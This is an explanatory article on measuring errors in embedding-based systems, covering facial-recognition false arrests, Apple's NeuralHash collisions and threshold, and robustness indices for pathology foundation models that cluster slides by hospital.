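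Williams was one of at least three innocent Black people whom Detroit police arrested after a false face match, according to Metro Times. This count alone doesn't give an error rate, which also depends on how many arrests followed a match. Three wrongful arrests would be 3% of 100 such arrests but 0.1% of 3,000. The true share could be higher in either case, because some mistakes may never be discovered. A person with a firm alibi is more likely to clear their name than one who was at home alone.

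Missed matches are even harder to count, because police may never find out that a search failed to return a guilty person who is in the gallery.

The settlement requires Detroit police to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used facial recognition. Fortune (2024) reports that they must notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The review could fill part of the gap by showing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were supported by other evidence. But an arrest with independent evidence can still be wrong, and searches that led to no arrest may have left few records.

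In a similar case, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using such systems for five years. Three thousand false matches would be a rate of 0.3% in a million searches, the same as in NIST's leaderboard, but 30% in 10,000 searches. The count therefore can't be used to judge the algorithm, but it matters for judging harm, because thousands of shoppers may have come under suspicion whatever the rate.

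### Apple's learned image fingerprint

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that identifies a picture even after someone resizes or compresses it, whereas an ordinary file checksum changes when a single pixel does. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to use NeuralHash, a perceptual hash based on a learned embedding, to compare photographs being uploaded to iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse.

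Contrastive training teaches the encoder to give altered copies of a picture nearby embeddings. The system then turns the embedding z into bits using fixed directions w₁, w₂ and so on. Bit i is 1 if wᵢ·z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, the embedding (0.6, −0.8) gives 1 for the direction (1, 0), 0 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 1), so its hash is 100. NeuralHash produces 96 bits.

If the directions are random, two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees get different values for any one bit with probability θ/180. The chance that all 96 bits agree is (1 − θ/180)⁹⁶:

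| Angle between embeddings | Expected number of differing bits | Chance of identical hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1° | 0.5 | 59% |
| 10° | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| 90° | 48 | about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ |

An exact match between two hashes is therefore strong evidence that the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Whether it is also evidence that the pictures are the same depends on the encoder.

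Within weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published pairs of different images with identical hashes, called collisions. They had made some of these pairs deliberately, but others occurred naturally. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow found two pairs of unrelated photographs in ImageNet with the same hash. ImageNet's photographs form about a trillion pairs, and if their embeddings were all at right angles, the expected number of collisions would be about 10⁻¹⁷. The encoder must have given the colliding photographs nearly identical embeddings, which is feature collapse.

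Two accidental collisions in a trillion pairs is a very low rate. Apple said that the extracted version was not the final one and that a second, separate hash on its servers would check each match. An account would need about 30 matches before a person at Apple reviewed it. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Requiring 30 matches gives strong protection if errors are independent. For example, if each innocent photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, an account with 10,000 photographs has an expected 0.01 false matches and a negligible chance of reaching 30. But ten photographs of the same scene have similar embeddings, so if one matches falsely, the others may too. Deliberate collisions aren't independent at all, so counting matches gives less protection against someone who chooses the pictures, which is why the second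 hash and the human review mattered.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and said in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. It cited privacy and security concerns, including the risk that a scanning system could be extended to other material, so the decision is not evidence about NeuralHash's error rate. Apple never deployed the system, and its false alarm rate on real accounts is therefore unknown.

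### Tissue slides grouped by hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue. Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on scanned slides, and engineers use their embeddings for many diagnostic tasks. Hospitals differ in their surgical techniques, their laboratory protocols and how they stain and scan tissue. These differences affect the image, so an encoder may place two slides close together because they come from the same hospital.

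An encoder that groups tissue slides purely by hospital can look accurate in testing. Suppose 90% of the slides from hospital A show cancer and 90% of those from hospital B don't. Most of the nearest neighbours of any slide from A will be cancerous, and most of those of any slide from B will be healthy. A nearest-neighbour classifier will therefore call every slide from A cancerous and every slide from B healthy, and be right 90% of the time. But it will be wrong about every healthy patient at A, and at a new hospital where half the slides show cancer, it can do no better than guessing.

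Researchers audit encoders for this problem by counting neighbours. For each slide, they find the k nearest slides in the embedding and sort them into four types:

| | Same disease | Different disease |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | a | c |
| Different hospital | b | d |

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the Robustness Index, which divides the number of neighbours with the same disease by the number from the same hospital. Neighbours that share both are counted in both numbers. With k = 50, only Virchow2 scored above one. For every other model, including UNI2-h, the other leading model, neighbours that shared only the hospital were at least as common as neighbours that shared only the disease.

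The audit also found that distance was strongly related to both cancer type and hospital across the whole embedding space, not only among nearest neighbours. In plots of the embeddings, slides clustered more clearly by hospital than by type of tissue or cancer. All the models evaluated, including the two best, represented the hospital to a large extent.

PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses a different version of the index. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), it counts only the two informative types of neighbour, b and c, and excludes neighbours from the same physical unit as the slide in question. The index is b/(b + c), with b and c each summed over all slides, and runs from 0 to 1.

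The two versions always agree on which factor is stronger, because the first is above one exactly when the second is above one half for the same neighbours, but their values can differ a lot. Suppose a = 30, b = 5, c = 10 and d = 5. The original index is 35/40, or about 0.88, which looks close to balanced. PathoROB's version is 5/15, or about 0.33, and shows that neighbours sharing only the hospital are twice as common as those sharing only the disease. The 30 neighbours that share both pull the original index towards one, although they don't show whether disease or hospital made them neighbours.

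Neither version has a fixed value for an encoder that knows nothing. If a collection has D diseases and H hospitals in equal and independent proportions, random neighbours give a PathoROB index of

(H − 1) / ((H − 1) + (D − 1))

The index expected by chance is 0.8 for two diseases and five hospitals, but 0.2 for five diseases and two hospitals. An index of 0.7 could therefore be worse than chance on one collection and much better than chance on another. Comparing models on the same collection is more reliable than concluding from a particular score that biology is dominant.

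The number of neighbours, k, also matters. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), another audit, set k to 25 instead of 50. It also added a silhouette score calculated from hospital labels, where a low value is good because it means hospitals don't form separate clusters. PathoROB tests values of k from 1 to 91, finds the one at which each model classifies disease best, and uses the median of those values for all the models. This puts the models on a common scale, but adding a new model can change the median and therefore the other models' scores.

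### Testing a correction for hospital effects

One proposed remedy is to train the encoders further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this to ten models, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h, the two that did best in the first audit. It evaluates them on PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Because the models range from strong to weak, the experiment can test whether fine-tuning helps only the weaker ones.

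An encoder's index can rise after fine-tuning without the encoder becoming more useful. In the earlier example, the index was 0.33 and 35 of the 50 neighbours shared the slide's disease. Suppose fine-tuning changes the counts to a = 20, b = 5, c = 2 and d = 23. The index more than doubles to 0.71, but only 25 neighbours now share the disease. The encoder has stopped grouping slides by hospital but is no better at grouping them by disease, and a vote among neighbours would be less reliable. A fair test therefore has to include diagnostic accuracy as well as the index.

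Fine-tuning could also remove information that a diagnosis needs. If nearly all examples of a rare tumour come from one hospital, training that suppresses features specific to that hospital may also suppress features of the tumour. Researchers can reduce this risk by using collections that include examples of each disease from several hospitals, but such collections may not exist for rare diseases.

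Some hospital information in the embedding may do little harm. A classifier trained on the embedding can learn to ignore directions irrelevant to the diagnosis, if its training slides come from enough hospitals. A nearest-neighbour search has no such training step, so hospital information is more likely to affect its results. The audits measure how the embeddings are arranged, not how many patients would be misdiagnosed.

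The most informative test would use slides from hospitals not used in fine-tuning, because an encoder can learn to ignore the stains and scanners of its training centres and still be affected by those of another. The index also needs a recorded label for any factor that might distort the embedding. If a hospital replaces its scanner and nobody records the change, slides from before and after may lie farther apart in the embedding, but the index will still count them as coming from the same place.
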